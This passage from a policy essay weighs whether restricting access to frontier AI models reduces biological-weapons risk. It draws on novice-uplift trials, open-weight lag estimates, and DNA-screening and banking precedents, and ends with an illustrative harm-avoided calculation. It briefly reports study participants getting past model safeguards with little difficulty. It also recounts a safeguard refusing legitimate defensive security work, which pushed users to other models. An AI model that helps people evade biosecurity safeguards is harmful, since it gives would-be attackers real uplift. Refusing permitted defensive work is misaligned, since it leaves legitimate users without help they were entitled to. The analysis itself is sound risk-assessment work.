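The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. The group with models also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight handicap and a large advantage.

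*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did coding tasks. Most of them did just one task, under one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

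Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, an increase of about three and a half times. The abstract's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On one virology test, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. Experts without AI scored 0.222, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The most obvious reason the studies' results differ is that novices at a computer could copy a model's answers, while participants in the laboratory had to carry out the experiments themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices would sometimes have scored higher by copying more. In the laboratory, participants had to keep samples sterile and recognise healthy cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants there also had to succeed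 at three difficult tasks in a row to count towards the main outcome, whereas a novice at a computer could get credit for one correct answer.

The participants differed too. Some in the computer study had tested AI models before, while the laboratory group got four hours of general training. Two in five of the laboratory participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have been the best way to get help.

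One computer task gave a result closer to the laboratory trial's. When Zhang and colleagues gave participants the main scientific paper on a virology problem, those with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Much of a model's benefit may come from finding the right paper. But this test had other problems, including incomplete instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that existing safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6 percent of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty" in getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a participant who never mentioned a safeguard may never have triggered one. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial doesn't test safeguards, but this makes it more useful for estimating the most misuse that these defences could prevent.

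If novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed with a model, about 30 percent of their successes (1 − 1/1.42) wouldn't have happened without it. The share is 62 percent at the top of the range and zero at the bottom. The accuracies in the computer study imply about 70 percent. Perfect access controls could prevent only the successes that depend on the model, and only if the novices had no substitute for it.

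Both studies used models from mid-2025. Participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, which scores 147 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. We don't know how much that difference would matter to a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people are getting better at using models and better tools may automate some of the laboratory work.

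### What developers say about their newest models

The public mostly has to rely on developers' own judgements of what the newest models can do. If Anthropic is right to treat even its earlier models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, restricting access could deny real help to people who want to make them.

Developers of other models have reported less concern. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta reports that its coding model performed at or below the level of similar open models on biology and chemistry tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection rates its model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited".

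These conclusions are hard to compare because Anthropic asked whether its model could do something dangerous, while Meta compared its model with what people could already download. Meta's approach measures what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report warns that small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by a hypothetical 5 percent, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the total risk would have risen by 63 percent.

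### How soon does an open model catch up?

Restricting access to a model loses most of its value once an open-weight model can do the same work. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

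Other estimates vary with the subject and the method:

- In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.
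- The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the general lag is nearer eight months.

A lag measured on a general index may not hold for biology, because many developers concentrate their training on mathematics and code. Of the mathematics and science questions that Reflection used to train Beam, 65 percent were mathematics and 4 percent were biology. A model trained this way could do well on a general index and still give poor guidance on virology.

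The little direct evidence on biology suggests a smaller gap. In a survey of threat actors, Zhang reports a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. On Epoch AI's general index, it is six to nine points below o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed models that summer. But the best models in the biology test all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to separate them.

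The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on a later evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would count an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower tested ability than a closed model, because users can train the open-weight model further, even on harmless-looking answers from a gated one. However, most of the tests use written questions, and the laboratory trial suggests that these are a poor guide to practical success. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore seems right to call it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

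It may already be too late to restrict access to the models used in the laboratory trial. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5, the strongest model used in the trial, though the difference is within the margin of error. If Kimi is as good at biology, restricting GPT-5 now would withhold very little. Restricting the newest models can still delay access to a dangerous ability by a few months. That delay is useful if others use it to prepare, for example by improving outbreak detection.

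Honest users can also switch to open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight ones to investigate an attack on its servers because Claude's safeguards had misclassified its defensive work as an attack. Biologists have a similar choice. Some had to wait up to five months before they could apply for access to Mythos. If open-weight models had matched Mythos in biology after the average lag of four months, attackers would have had an equivalent before those biologists could apply.

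### Have customer checks worked elsewhere?

Screening DNA synthesis orders is the closest precedent. A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it from a specialist company. A careful company compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and checks that the customer is a legitimate scientist. If something looks wrong, it can ask questions before shipping.

Auditors can test this system by placing orders, and they have found companies that filled orders they should have questioned. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which measures models' practical biology skills, recommends stronger screening. It also suggests that developers suppress, for all users, one skill that could undermine screening, and offer some others only through tiered access. An AI provider could copy the audits as well as the screening, because if nobody tests its access programme with false applications,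 the provider may be admitting people it should reject without knowing it.

DNA companies have an easier job than AI providers in some respects. They know exactly what the customer wants them to make, while an AI provider has to guess what someone will do with an explanation of immune responses. They also ship a physical product to an address. Most importantly, their checks apply whichever model the customer used, even one running on a home computer. DNA screening can therefore stop someone who has avoided every AI provider's restrictions, provided that person needs to order DNA and can't find a careless supplier.

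Banks have far more experience with KYC, but their results are not encouraging. By most estimates, the authorities recover only a small share of criminal money, despite the billions that banks spend on compliance. The recovered money understates the benefit of the checks, because it leaves out criminals who gave up or had to pay more to hide their profits. But nobody can observe the crimes that didn't happen, so the full benefit is uncertain even after decades of checks.

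We could learn very little about vetting AI users from banks' success rate against money laundering. Launderers move money repeatedly, so banks have many chances to catch them, and catching even half of them does a good deal of good. With biological weapons, the one attempt that gets through could cause most of the harm. Courts also eventually confirm some of banks' suspicions, whereas AI providers rarely learn whether a flagged scientist meant any harm. And although criminals can avoid banks by using cash, people who avoid a vetted AI provider can turn to other models, which become more capable every few months.

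### A rough calculation

A simple formula brings the unknowns together:

**Harm avoided = attempts × share that need the gated model × share stopped × harm per success**

"Attempts" here means attempts that would succeed with the gated model's full help. "Need" means they would fail without that help, even with the best open-weight model. All values below are illustrative.

Suppose there are 20 such attempts, 30 percent need the gated model, the defences stop half of those, and each success causes 100 units of harm. The defences then prevent 300 units of harm (20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 100) out of a possible 2,000. In the next table, only the share of attempts that need the gated model changes.

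| Share that need the gated model (illustrative) | Harm avoided | Percentage of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 units | 30% |
| 30% | 300 units | 15% |
| 10% | 100 units | 5% |
| 1% | 10 units | 0.5% |

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the harm avoided, so the most important unknown is the one that could be furthest from the guess. Perfect vetting and monitoring could only double the harm avoided, by raising the share stopped from half to all. But the share that need the gated model could fall from 30 percent to 1 percent when a good open-weight model comes out. The number of attempts and the harm per success may be even more uncertain, and they matter a great deal when deciding how much to spend on biosecurity, but they don't change the percentage of harm that these defences prevent.

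The lag determines how long the higher share lasts. Suppose 30 percent of attempts need a new model until an open one catches up, and 3 percent afterwards. With a four-month lag, the average over a year is 12 percent and the defences avoid 120 units. With an eight-month lag, the average is 21 percent and they avoid 210. Whether public benchmarks understate the gap therefore matters almost as much in this example as doubling the share stopped. Each time a provider released a better model, a new lag would begin, but only for what the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

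The formula also does not show differences between attackers. Suppose 10 of the 20 attempts come from novices, who depend heavily on the model and are easy to stop, and the other 10 come from experts, who depend on it less and are harder to stop.

| Illustrative values | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Share that need the gated model | 50% | 10% |
| Share stopped | 80% | 20% |
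| Harm per success | 20 units | 180 units |
| Harm avoided | 80 units | 36 units |

The averages are still 30 percent, half and 100 units, but the defences now avoid only 116 units instead of 300, because they work best against the people who would do the least damage. In this example, stopping every novice would avoid another 20 units. Raising the share of experts stopped from 20 to 40 percent would avoid another 36, but a provider would have to catch people whose credentials may be genuine.
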